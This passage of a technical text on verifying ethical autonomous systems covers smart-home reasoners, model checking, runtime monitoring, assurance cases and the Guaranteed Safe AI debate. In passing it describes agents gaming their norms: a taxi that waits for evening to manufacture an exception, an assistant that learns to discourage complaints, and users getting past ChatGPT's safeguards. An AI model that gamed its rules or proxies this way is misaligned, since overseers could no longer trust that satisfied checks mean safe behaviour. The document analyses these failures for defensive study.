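All these guarantees depend on the labels, but a labelling error affects a filter differently from a policy learned through punishment. If a filter's classifier overlooks a guest once, the home may record her on that occasion. If the classifier overlooked guests under blankets throughout training, the home was never punished for recording them and may have learned to do so whenever it could. Correcting the classifier afterwards would not change the learned policy. In π-NoCCHIO, the designer can even remove the avatars after training to protect the stakeholders' private information, and reconnect them only to investigate an accident.

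The agent must also be able to represent the distinctions that the norms make. In the larger maze, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The prover drew the right conclusions, but the agent's features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their colour, so it continued to avoid both kinds. After Neufeld added a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

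Shields and planners can also fail because their model of the world is wrong. Svegliato and colleagues' car plans with a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic on each road. A plan that used five roads and neglected a duty only in heavy traffic would have an expected 5 × 0.2 = 1 violation, which meets a limit of one. If the true chance were 40%, the expected number would be 2, which exceeds the limit even though the calculation was correct.

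An agent can learn the model from experience, but this is difficult to scale. Alcaraz describes a method by Makarova and Abbas in which the agent learns the transition probabilities and then computes a policy that avoids states that violate the norms. This method offers more formal guarantees than π-NoCCHIO, but the agent has to remember where each action leads in each state, and the method assumes that the norms never conflict. For π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz reports only test results and lists formal guarantees as future work.

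The taxi grid is small enough that an engineer could obtain some guarantees by freezing the learned policy and model-checking it. With 100 tiles, 60 time steps and two passengers who may or may not still be waiting, there are at most 100 × 60 × 4 = 24,000 states. The check could establish that the taxi never violates a norm. The taxi that waited for evening would also pass, unless the engineer recorded who was responsible for each exception and checked that the taxi never used one it had brought about itself.

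## Re-verifying when contexts or values change

A model checker's result applies only to the version of the system it examined. A smart home may run for years, during which its residents, its software and the law will all change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that a context can change between decisions, while people's goals and values shift over longer periods. The search used for Juno already covered every sequence of known contexts, so switching between them needs no new proof. A new proof is needed when contexts or values are added that change the encoding that was verified.

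### What each change invalidates

| Change | What still holds | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| A designer adds a context | Results for runs in which the new guard is never true | Consistency with the other contexts, and every run in which the new guard becomes true |
| A user edits a value | Proofs that the reasoner implements its ethical theory correctly | Scenario properties, such as evacuation in a fire |
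| Engineers retrain a classifier | Proofs that cover every combination of beliefs | Error rates, conformal thresholds and any proof about the network |
| Society's norms shift | The old proofs, but possibly of the wrong properties | Which properties the system should now satisfy, and whether it does |

Suppose a home has ten guards and an eleventh is added for a newborn baby. The number of combinations doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, and the number of possible transitions between them quadruples to about 4.2 million. The old proof leaves half of the combinations and three quarters of the transitions unchecked.

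The effect of retraining depends on what the learned component provides. If it provides rules, retraining is equivalent to editing the encoded rules. If it chooses the actions, a filter still blocks forbidden ones, but any check done on the frozen policy no longer applies after retraining.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) distinguishes strengthening a norm from relaxing it. This distinction affects which proofs need rechecking when norms change. A stricter norm that only removes permitted actions works like a learned model's veto. Prohibitions that were already proved still hold, but the system may no longer meet an obligation. A relaxed norm works like a model that can add permissions, so the system may violate prohibitions as well as obligations.

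A proof cannot show that a norm has changed. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) warns that as people's values evolve, the values built into a system will deviate from them. Someone therefore has to review the properties being verified from time to time.

### One pass through the smart home

Dennis and Fisher suggest a procedure for systems that adapt to their users:

1. Learn the users' value orderings or norms.
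2. Store them symbolically, so that a verifier can read them.
3. Re-verify the system during operation against standard scenarios.
4. Flag any preference that appears contrary to standard ethics.

They give the idea only a few sentences and report no implementation. The Juno team had already assumed that users would edit their own encodings, for example when their attitude to children's screen time changed. Dennis and colleagues thought trial and error would be enough for some edits, but not for those involving safety.

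Suppose a parent whose baby keeps waking raises the penalty for noise at night. The utilities below are illustrative, except for safety's value of 50, which comes from Juno's default model. Evacuating always makes noise, letting everyone sleep scores 0, and the example ignores the cost of the lights. The stored scenario requires the home to evacuate whenever it believes there is a fire.

| Penalty for noise at night | Score for evacuating in a fire | Stored scenario | Probability of fire needed to evacuate |
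|---|---|---|---|
| 5, before the edit | 50 − 5 = 45 | Passes | Above 10% |
| 60, after the edit | 50 − 60 = −10 | **Fails** | Never enough |
| 40, first repair | 50 − 40 = 10 | Passes | Above 80% |
| 60, but 0 in a fire, second repair | 50 | Passes | Above 55% |

The home checks the edit before using it. The model checker returns a run in which there is a fire at night and the home does not wake anyone. The home keeps the old penalty and shows the parent this run, explaining that avoiding noise would now count for more than safety. If the home had learned the penalty from the parent's habit of silencing announcements, nobody would have chosen 60, and the parent might first learn of it from this message.

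The parent could lower the penalty to 40, or keep it at 60 and have the fire context set it to 0. In the second case, Juno's consistency condition would require the penalty of 60 to apply only on nights without a fire. Both repairs pass the stored scenario.

The last column shows a problem that the scenario misses. If q is the probability of fire, the first repair gives evacuation an expected score of 50q − 40, which is positive only when q is above 0.8. The second gives 50q − 60(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 0.55. Before the edit, a probability of 0.1 was enough. A home that uses its utilities to decide when to act on uncertain evidence would therefore fail to respond to many fires that it responded to before. The stored scenario can't reveal this because in it the home already believes there is a fire. A second scenario, with a 20% probability of fire, would expose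 the problem in both repairs.

Other dangers may have no scenario. If the list includes fire but not carbon monoxide, the second repair passes, and the home gives no alarm when carbon monoxide builds up.

Checks on the rules themselves can find some of these gaps. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe tools for checking rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless …". In one example, a care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but another rule forbids calling for four minutes if a person has fallen and does not agree to a call. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the first rule requires a call by the third minute, which the second rule blocks. One tool detects such conflicts between pairs of rules. Another takes a list of things the system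 must remain able to do and looks for rules that make them impossible. "Wake people at night" would be a sensible entry for the home.

### What repeated checking costs

Model checking is slow compared with an edit that takes a second. ETHAN's checks took more than 20 seconds for 54 states. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, notes that repeating a full check after every learning step may be difficult or even impossible.

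An edit often affects only part of the search, though. Juno rebuilds its model from the default in every cycle, so an edit to the night context matters only when it is night. With ten guards, 512 combinations include a fire, and 256 of those also include night. If the home has stored its choices from the last check, it needs to recompute only those 256. If it chooses evacuation immediately in all 512, the fire property holds in whatever order the contexts occur. An edit to the default model requires recomputing all 512, and rules that carry beliefs from one cycle to the next may require the full search.

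This is a simple form of incremental model checking, which *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes as reusing parts of earlier computations for new models or specifications. Similar methods exist for neural networks. A common type of verifier splits a problem into cases, according to which of the network's units are active, until it can settle each case. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) covers updated networks with the same architecture, such as retrained ones, and starts from an adapted version of the case division that worked for the old network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers changes to the property that a fixed network has to satisfy. It records combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out, and reuses them where this is sound.

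Neither can show that a retrained classifier still recognises fires. Engineers have to test it again on labelled examples, which is quick if they have kept some aside. But if they retrain until the classifier passes on the same 49 fires, passing is no longer good evidence that it will recognise a new one.

### Monitoring the running system

*Runtime verification* checks a system's behaviour against formal properties while the system operates. It checks only the current run, so it takes far less computation than searching all possible runs, but it cannot show whether other runs would satisfy the properties.

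Costantini proposes agents that check themselves in this way, at a frequency the designer chooses. Each check can specify the events that trigger it, a property that should hold over some interval, later events that would make the check irrelevant, and a countermeasure. In the home, a smoke alarm could trigger a check that an evacuation begins within two minutes, unless a resident cancels the alarm. If no evacuation begins, the agent could call the fire brigade as the countermeasure.

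Monitoring requires the two-minute limit. No monitor can observe a violation of □( B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate) ), because the evacuation might still come later. With the limit, a monitor can detect a violation, but only after the two minutes have passed.

*Runtime enforcement* goes further by correcting the system's behaviour. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer built for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. One component turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the user is asleep". A formal model of nine rules turns these conditions into obligations, and another component turns the obligations into tasks for the robot. When the rules change, engineers analyse the new version and upload it to the running enforcer.

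The enforcer produced the right obligations in all 750 tests. It added 76.1 milliseconds on average, of which the formal model accounted for only 1.68. However, the tests used random values for the conditions instead of the robot's perception. Like the proofs about Juno, they show that the enforcer derives the right obligations from the facts it receives.

A monitor has the same limitation. If the home's classifier fails to detect a guest under a blanket, the camera records her, and a monitor that uses the same classifier reports no violation. A separate motion sensor might catch the error, unless the blanket hides her from that too.

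A monitor can check some assumptions about a classifier without knowing the true facts. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the weakest condition on a network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies a property. Proving that the network meets this condition is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. If an evacuation takes three cycles and stops when the fire report disappears, part of the condition would be that a reported fire stays reported for three cycles. A monitor can detect whether the report flickers, but not whether the classifier has missed a fire.

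### Noticing that no known context fits

Juno can easily detect when none of its guards is true, and it then uses the default model. But an unfamiliar situation will usually match some guard. During a gas leak at night, for example, the night guard is true, so the home applies the night encoding as usual.

The enforcer for the care robot has a similar difficulty. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they treat a situation as ethically acceptable if it triggers no rule. If the rules are incomplete, they say, the system may behave unacceptably with no way to recover. The enforcer's output is the same for an acceptable situation and for an unacceptable one that the rules fail to cover, because no rule fires in either case.

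Designers therefore need evidence from outside the rules. One approach is to monitor the assumptions made at design time, as *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposes. A home designed for at most six people could detect that twenty have arrived for a party. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds that such assumptions should be easy to monitor and easy for people to understand, even if this means assuming more than the proof needs. Assuming more leads to more false alarms, since a party of seven would break the six-person assumption but may be harmless.

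Conformal prediction can also provide a warning. If no context has a low enough score, the prediction set is empty, and the situation resembles none of the calibration examples. A set that contains almost every context is also a warning. The absence of a warning proves little, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a kind of situation that was absent from its training data.

### Stopping, asking or following a fixed rule

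Once the home detects an unfamiliar situation, it can stop, ask a person or follow a fixed rule. Stopping suits a home that was about to record somebody or lock a door, but it can also leave people in danger. Juno's "do nothing" left the residents in a burning house. In the care-robot example from Calinescu and colleagues, the rule against calling for help without consent would leave an unconscious person on the floor, because they can't consent. The repair limits the ban to people who respond, so the robot needs a new ability to ask whether the person is okay and recognise a reply.

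Asking a person works only if someone can answer. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that humans must still take responsibility when a self-driving car meets an ethical dilemma or a situation outside its scope. Under what they call conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must be ready to intervene on request. A sleeping resident can't do this, so a request needs a deadline and a fallback action if nobody answers in time. Under one such rule, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the care robot must gently wake them within five minutes or otherwise alert a nurse, though most houses have no nurse on duty.

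A fixed rule always gives an answer, and engineers can verify it in advance because it depends on few facts. For example, the home could start an evacuation if it detects smoke and nobody responds within 30 seconds. But a rule written for familiar dangers can cause harm when the danger is unfamiliar. If the smoke comes from a chemical fire next door, the residents may be safer indoors.

These options work best in sequence. The home pauses any action it can safely postpone, asks for help, and follows the fixed rule if no answer arrives by the deadline, which should depend on how quickly the harm could grow. The answer applies only to the present case, like a single piece of advice in GRACE, and turning it into a new context requires another round of checks.

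### Who may approve a change

The parent's edit also affected everyone else asleep in the house. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard* and *soft* ethics. Hard ethics covers constraints from law, regulation and safety, which nobody may negotiate away. Soft ethics covers the remaining choices, such as how to balance privacy against convenience. Evacuation would fall under hard ethics and the noise penalty under soft ethics. The failed scenario shows why the home must check even an edit to a soft-ethics choice against the hard constraints.

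Costantini allows for a different arrangement, in which learned rules can sometimes override behaviour fixed at design time. This could correct a bad design rule, such as one that prevents an evacuation. It also means that learned rules could override any constraint the designer has not exempted.

Within soft ethics, residents may still disagree. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot that applies one user's ranked preferences equally to everybody it serves. This prevents users from giving their own emergencies special treatment, but the other people have no say in the ranking. Suppose the parent replaces the siren with a soft chime, and the lodger is hard of hearing. The fire scenario still passes because the home attempts an evacuation, and everyone gets the same chime, but the lodger sleeps through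 it.

A model checker could help identify whom to consult. It could list every combination of contexts in which the old and new encodings lead to different actions, and Juno's model already records which people an action affects. The home could then require consent from anyone who would be less protected. This fails for people the model leaves out, such as a visiting carer. Autili and colleagues leave open how to account for affected people who cannot or do not take part. Experts can only partly substitute for them. The four who reviewed the care robot's rules were all researchers who had published on rules of this type, so the review included no patients.

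If the residents can't agree, the home has to run on some encoding in the meantime. Keeping the old one is simple but favours whoever set up the home. A device that shakes the lodger's bed might satisfy both sides in the alarm case, though the designer would have to add it as a new action and check that too.

Changes in society's norms usually reach a home system through its manufacturer. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) notes that changing an explicit norm affects every agent governed by it, and that designers can revise the norms and switch the system over at a suitable point. The switch should clearly not happen during an evacuation. Because each household has made its own edits, an update that passes the manufacturer's tests may still fail in a particular home. Each home system therefore has to rerun its stored scenarios.

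Autili and colleagues also want systems to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation. A useful record for the home would include who approved an edit and which counterexamples they had seen, so that the lodger could challenge the chime later. The record would also reveal a lot about how the family lives, so the residents would have to decide who may read it.

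## Judging what the whole system guarantees

Suppose a housing association is deciding whether to install the smart home in its flats. The manufacturer supplies a proof about the reasoner, test results for the classifiers, a comparison of the home's rules with the verdicts of a panel of judges, and a log from the filter that blocks forbidden actions. Each document supports a separate claim, but the association wants a single estimate of how often the home will do something unacceptable.

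### Adding up the failure rates

For any one decision, let

- F mean that the home's beliefs about the relevant facts are true,
- R mean that, given true beliefs, its rules permit only acceptable actions,
- E mean that the home does only what its reasoner permits.

The proof shows that the reasoner applies its rules correctly to its beliefs. If F, R and E all hold, the action is therefore acceptable, so an unacceptable action requires at least one of them to fail:

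Pr(unacceptable action) ≤ Pr(not F) + Pr(not R) + Pr(not E).

Without the proof, the sum would need a fourth term for errors in reasoning. With illustrative failure rates of 1% for facts, 0.5% for rules and 0.1% for enforcement, the total failure rate is at most 1.6%, or up to 16 expected failures in 1,000 decisions. A home that reconsiders its lights every ten minutes makes about 1,000 decisions a week.

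The sum is a valid upper bound however the failures are related. If they never coincide, the chance of at least one is 1.6%. If they are independent, it is 1.59%, and if they coincide as often as possible, it is 1%. Independence matters much more when engineers multiply failure rates, as they would to estimate how often two classifiers miss the same fire. An assessor needs evidence of independence before accepting such a product, but not before accepting a sum.

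The rates must also share a unit, such as failures per decision. A classifier that misses 2% of fires does not fail in 2% of decisions, because most decisions involve no fire. If a decision depends on five facts and the home gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the term for facts can be as high as 5%. E can also fail without any malfunction, because Juno's "do nothing" is an action that the reasoner never assessed.

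A total of 1.6% does not show how serious the failures are. Sixteen failures could be sixteen lamps left on or sixteen missed fires. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, gives the example of a car that misreads a give-way sign. Mistaking it for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. The association should therefore ask for separate totals for evacuation, privacy and minor conveniences.

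### What the figure for the rules measures

The 1% and 0.1% describe events that somebody can check, such as whether there was a fire or whether the camera came on. The 0.5% measures how often the home's rules differ from the judgements of the people who assessed the test cases. If those people disagree about whether to record a confused resident for her own safety, no instrument can settle which of them was right.

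Changing the panel can therefore change the figure even if the home stays the same. Suppose the home's rules differ from the panel's majority verdict in 5 of 1,000 cases, and a second panel reverses that verdict in 20 of the 1,000, all close calls. The rules then differ from the new majority in 15 to 25 cases, depending on how many of the original 5 it reversed. The rate for rules rises from 0.5% to between 1.5% and 2.5%, and the bound for the whole system rises from 1.6% to between 2.6% and 3.6%.

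Leaving out the disputed cases would make the figure more stable, but it would then apply only to questions on which people already agree. Reporting agreed and disputed cases separately, and stating who judged them, would be more honest. The combined claim would then be that this panel would have rejected at most 1.6% of the home's decisions, which is weaker than claiming that the home acts rightly 98.4% of the time.

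### How many trials support a claim

Testers often report that a system had no failures. What this shows depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The confidence level describes the test method, meaning that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 trials at most about 5% of the time. If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials in total to support the same claim.

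If each of the three rates has a 5% chance of exceeding its stated bound, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in the total of 1.6%, testers need to be more than 95% confident in each bound.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in this rate alone | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, 1% | 299 | 408 |
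| Rules, 0.5% | 598 | 817 |
| Enforcement, 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,093 |

These numbers hold only if the developer chose the system before running the trials. A developer who tests twenty classifiers, each with a true failure rate of 1%, should expect about one of them to pass 300 trials by luck. If the developer submits only that one, its clean record proves very little, so an assessor should ask how many other versions were tested and failed.

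This method is impractical for showing very low failure rates. Supporting a rate of one in a million requires three million failure-free trials, which would take 57 years in a home that makes one decision every ten minutes. Simulation is faster, but someone must then show that the simulated home behaves like a real one. Proof is most useful for claims of such low failure rates, as long as they concern something engineers can model exactly, such as the filter's logic.

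### Rare contexts and changing conditions

The 3/n rule applies to the mixture of situations in the trials. If one occasion in 10,000 involves a fire, 300 randomly chosen occasions have a 97% chance of including no fire, so a home that never evacuated anyone would probably pass. Collecting 300 fires by random sampling would take about three million occasions.

Testers can instead test each context separately, but 300 trials for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts come to 307,200 trials. They can then calculate the overall failure rate as

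p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is the share of decisions made in a context and each p is the failure rate there. Suppose a home fails in 0.1% of decisions when only the family is present and 5% when a guest is staying. If guests are there for a tenth of its decisions, the overall rate is 0.59%. If the family takes in a lodger whom the home treats as a guest, and she is there for half of its decisions, the rate rises to 2.55%. No component has changed, and both of the original test results are still correct.

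Deploying a system can change the conditions it operates in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record may no longer predict the failure rate. Similarly, residents might stop checking the stove once they trust the home to monitor it.

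Trials may also be less independent than they look. Three hundred frames from a video of one kitchen fire amount to little more than one trial, because the same camera angle and smoke affect them all.

An average failure rate is almost irrelevant against an adversary. If a smart home wrongly unlocks the door for 0.1% of possible requests, a burglar who finds one of those requests can use it every time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Random trials can't bound how often someone searching for failures will succeed. A proof can rule out those failures if the model includes everything the burglar can do.

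### The ethical Turing test

Developers of ethical machines often test much less than this. Dyoub and Lisi report that most work on implementing machine ethics includes no evaluation or only an informal one, sometimes just a few example scenarios. Anderson and Anderson advocate an alternative, the *ethical Turing test*. The machine and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

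The evaluation of GenEth was close to such a test, but only about eleven of its questions concerned new cases. Even if those eleven were a random sample of the dilemmas the program might face, a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that its rate of disagreement was at most 24%.

More questions would narrow that range, but the test's main weakness would remain: it measures agreement with the chosen ethicists. A machine would get full marks for copying all their prejudices and lose marks for noticing a consideration they had overlooked. The pass mark is also arbitrary, because the rate at which ethicists agree with each other might be very different for another set of questions. If they agree on only 85% of one set, a machine that agrees with one of them on 85% of it has done as well as a colleague would.

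Counting matches also gives every question equal weight. A home that answered 27 questions about lighting as expected but got one about evacuation wrong would score 96%. The test is more useful if a wrong answer to certain questions means failing the whole test, as with the scenario properties that engineers check in Juno.

In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues write that benchmarks for ethical decisions are in their infancy and consist of small collections that researchers assembled ad hoc. They hope for more robust benchmarks, which might also help to supply training data. An assessor would need to keep the data used for testing separate from the data used for training.

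That paper presents a disagreement among its four authors about how much formal reasoning can achieve. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu want each action to be the conclusion of a formal proof, so that a program can check every step. Louise Dennis replies that errors can still enter when someone encodes the ethical knowledge, as they did in the home that would not evacuate. All four accept that testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment are currently essential.

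### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something an assessor can examine, such as a proof, a test or an expert's opinion. For evacuation, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The home attempts an evacuation whenever it believes there is a fire | Model checking | An action or belief missing from the model |
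| The classifier reports at least 98% of fires | Tests on recorded fires | A new camera, or a kind of fire absent from the recordings |
| The rules reflect the residents' judgement | Verdicts from a panel and scenario checks | Residents whom nobody consulted |
| The alarm wakes everyone | Trials in occupied flats | A resident who is hard of hearing |

The last column matters most to the housing association because it shows which changes should prompt a new assessment. The table also shows where the argument could fail. The people who labelled the recordings for the classifier's tests might have counted only visible flames as a fire, while the residents might also count smouldering bedding. In that case, both pieces of evidence could be sound and the combined claim still false.

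Farrell and colleagues list as an open problem how to be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property. They also ask whether one can quantify the overall confidence that a mixture of proofs and tests supports. Adding failure rates works only for evidence expressed as a rate. Claims such as "the panel was representative" and "the model includes every relevant action" aren't expressed that way, so an assessor has to judge them without a formula.

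One approach gives each component a specification of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property is guaranteed". Engineers can then verify each component with whichever technique suits it, and check that its guarantees meet the assumptions of the next. In the home example, the classifier's specification might guarantee a report within ten seconds in 98% of fires, while the reasoner's might assume that a reported fire stays reported for three cycles. Engineers can see this mismatch before installing anything, because the classifier's specification doesn't guarantee that it will keep reporting a fire.

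### Certification

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they stress is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Regulators usually rely on standards, in which panels of experts explain how to demonstrate compliance. One such standard, ISO 13482, covers the safety of personal care robots, including mobile servants.

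In 2020 Fisher and colleagues found that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty. Engineers also couldn't use the written standards in a verification tool until somebody turned them into formal properties. Fisher and colleagues therefore proposed a framework that divides an autonomous system into three layers (low-level reactions, explicit rules, and broader principles for situations the rules don't cover), and discussed how a regulator might approach each.

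They add that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has misread the limit, or because it has concluded that only speeding will avoid an accident. A test that records only the speed can't distinguish these cases, which need different repairs. An agent with explicit beliefs and rules can supply the reason. A neural network that controls the car directly generally can't, and the explanation a language model gives may not be what produced its decision.

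Six years later, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes much the same gap. Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop included Dennis and Fisher, treat ethics as a quality engineers should specify and evaluate, along with safety, privacy and transparency. But they find that social, legal and ethical properties are hard to express in existing modelling languages. They report progress in verifying neural networks in isolation, but describe turning those results into guarantees about a whole system as an open problem.

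Their case studies show how designers currently work around it. DAISY, a prototype for assessing emergency patients, applies rules written by clinicians and leaves the final judgement to a clinician, though nobody has yet evaluated it with real patients. A proposed robot for inspecting nuclear plants has a safety system that is physically separate from its controls. Farrell and colleagues also suggest that learned components may sometimes belong only in parts of a system that are not safety-critical. They acknowledge that such restrictions have a drawback, since a designer can make a system safe by leaving it with almost no autonomy.

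The roadmap puts templates for assurance evidence within the next ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty years, and certified systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning more than twenty years away. A housing association that has to decide this year will therefore need to write its own list of required evidence.

### How far can proof reach?

Juno's proof stops at the agent's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that extend to effects in the world. They call this family of approaches *Guaranteed Safe AI*, and it has three components:

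- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

In the home, the world model would cover how smoke spreads and how people move, and the specification might require everyone to be outside within five minutes of a fire starting. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications by how much safety they would provide. One level on their scale uses logic for the overall structure and neural networks to recognise human concepts within it. This is essentially the hybrid design, in which a verified reasoner uses learned facts.

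They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to better theory, not just more testing. But engineers know the equations that govern bridges, and critics of the programme doubt that anything similar exists for people and households.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, the starting conditions would be very hard to measure accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software would run correctly but had no proof that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about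 biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the main reply, which is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation* if it includes everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't. A proof that covers every possibility in the model then covers the real world too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

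This works well for a boiler. For an evacuation, the possible behaviours have to include a resident going back for the cat or refusing to leave, so the property "everyone is outside within five minutes" is false in the model, however well the home performs. Removing those behaviours may make the property provable, but it also makes the model unsound. The designer could instead prove that the home warns everyone and unlocks the exits, which is useful but much closer to what Juno already offers.

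The dispute is largely about how often this will happen. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. Another dismisses useful approximations of this kind as infeasible but calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. It does not follow that people could inspect such a model, because a network might predict residents' behaviour accurately without anyone understanding how. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when modelling humans.

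Some of the criticism is aimed at a stronger claim than the programme needs. Dickson objects to the idea of guaranteeing a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answers that the approach does not depend on a rate of zero, because the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps does so in reality with a probability of at least

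(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a home system makes a decision every ten minutes and its world model is 99.9% reliable at each step (ε = 0.1%), the guarantee is 87% over a day but only 36% over a week. Guarantees over long periods therefore need a much more reliable world model.

Defenders of the programme therefore suggest guarantees over short periods. In one arrangement, a sophisticated controller may act freely as long as a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier checks only a few steps ahead and switches control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. In the home, a learned controller could manage the doors and lights, provided the fixed evacuation routine would still work from any state the controller left them in. The guarantee then depends on a good model of the evacuation routine, which is far easier to build than a model of family life.

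Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as "no complaints", may match the absence of harm in ordinary use but stop doing so once a system optimises for the substitute, since an assistant could learn to discourage complaints. Norm avoidance is a similar problem, because the agent satisfies the formula while defeating its purpose.

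Specifying the whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can define in formulas what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, and so is "everyone gets out of the house". "The home never manipulates a resident" is less clear, because manipulation is itself hard to define.

Farrell and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They want engineers to identify first which questions formal methods can answer, and to combine formal methods with simulation, testing and monitoring for the rest. They also accept that nobody can guarantee absolute safety for a system in an unpredictable environment. Without settling the larger dispute, the housing association can accept a proof that the home never issues a command to record a guest whose presence it has registered, and can treat any proof about what residents will do as only as reliable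 as the proof's model of them.

### What a verifier cannot decide

Some limits would remain even with a perfect world model. No program can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it will ever do something forbidden. The proof is short:

1. Suppose such a checker exists, and it can tell whether any given program will ever turn on the bedroom camera.
2. Take an arbitrary program Q, and write a new program that runs Q without access to the camera and then turns the camera on.
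3. The new program turns the camera on if and only if Q eventually finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

The same argument applies to ethical decisions. If a visitor asks the home to run a program for her, and running it is wrong exactly when it would eventually unlock the door, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether the home may run it.

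This result concerns arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose a restricted one. Juno has a finite number of beliefs and actions, so a model checker will eventually finish its search. A verifier can also reject any program it can't prove safe, which means it will reject some harmless programs but won't approve a dangerous one. Often the home can run the visitor's program behind a filter that blocks any command to unlock the door, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program would issue one.

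*Verification and Validation*, an online summary of research on AI agents, notes that keeping a behavioural standard decidable means limiting what the agent can do. It also says that layered architectures can't give meaningful guarantees. That seems too strong for a filter, which can guarantee that a command never reaches the lock. But it is a fair warning about consequences, because the filter can't determine whether keeping the door shut will harm somebody.

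A finite system can still be too large to check one state at a time. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far more than any computer could visit. Even for a single decision, checking whether any combination of yes-or-no facts would lead a set of rules to permit a forbidden action is a form of the *satisfiability problem*, which is NP-complete. Every known method for solving it takes exponentially long in the worst case. Checking whether some sequence of actions could lead to a forbidden state is a planning problem. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

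The choice of ethical theory affects how much computation a system needs. To enforce a ban on certain commands, a smart home only has to look up each command in a list. To choose the action with the best long-term consequences, it has to consider what might follow each option. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten actions, before counting anything the residents might do. An agent that can't finish this calculation in time has to approximate it or use a default, and a proof about the ideal calculation doesn't apply to either.

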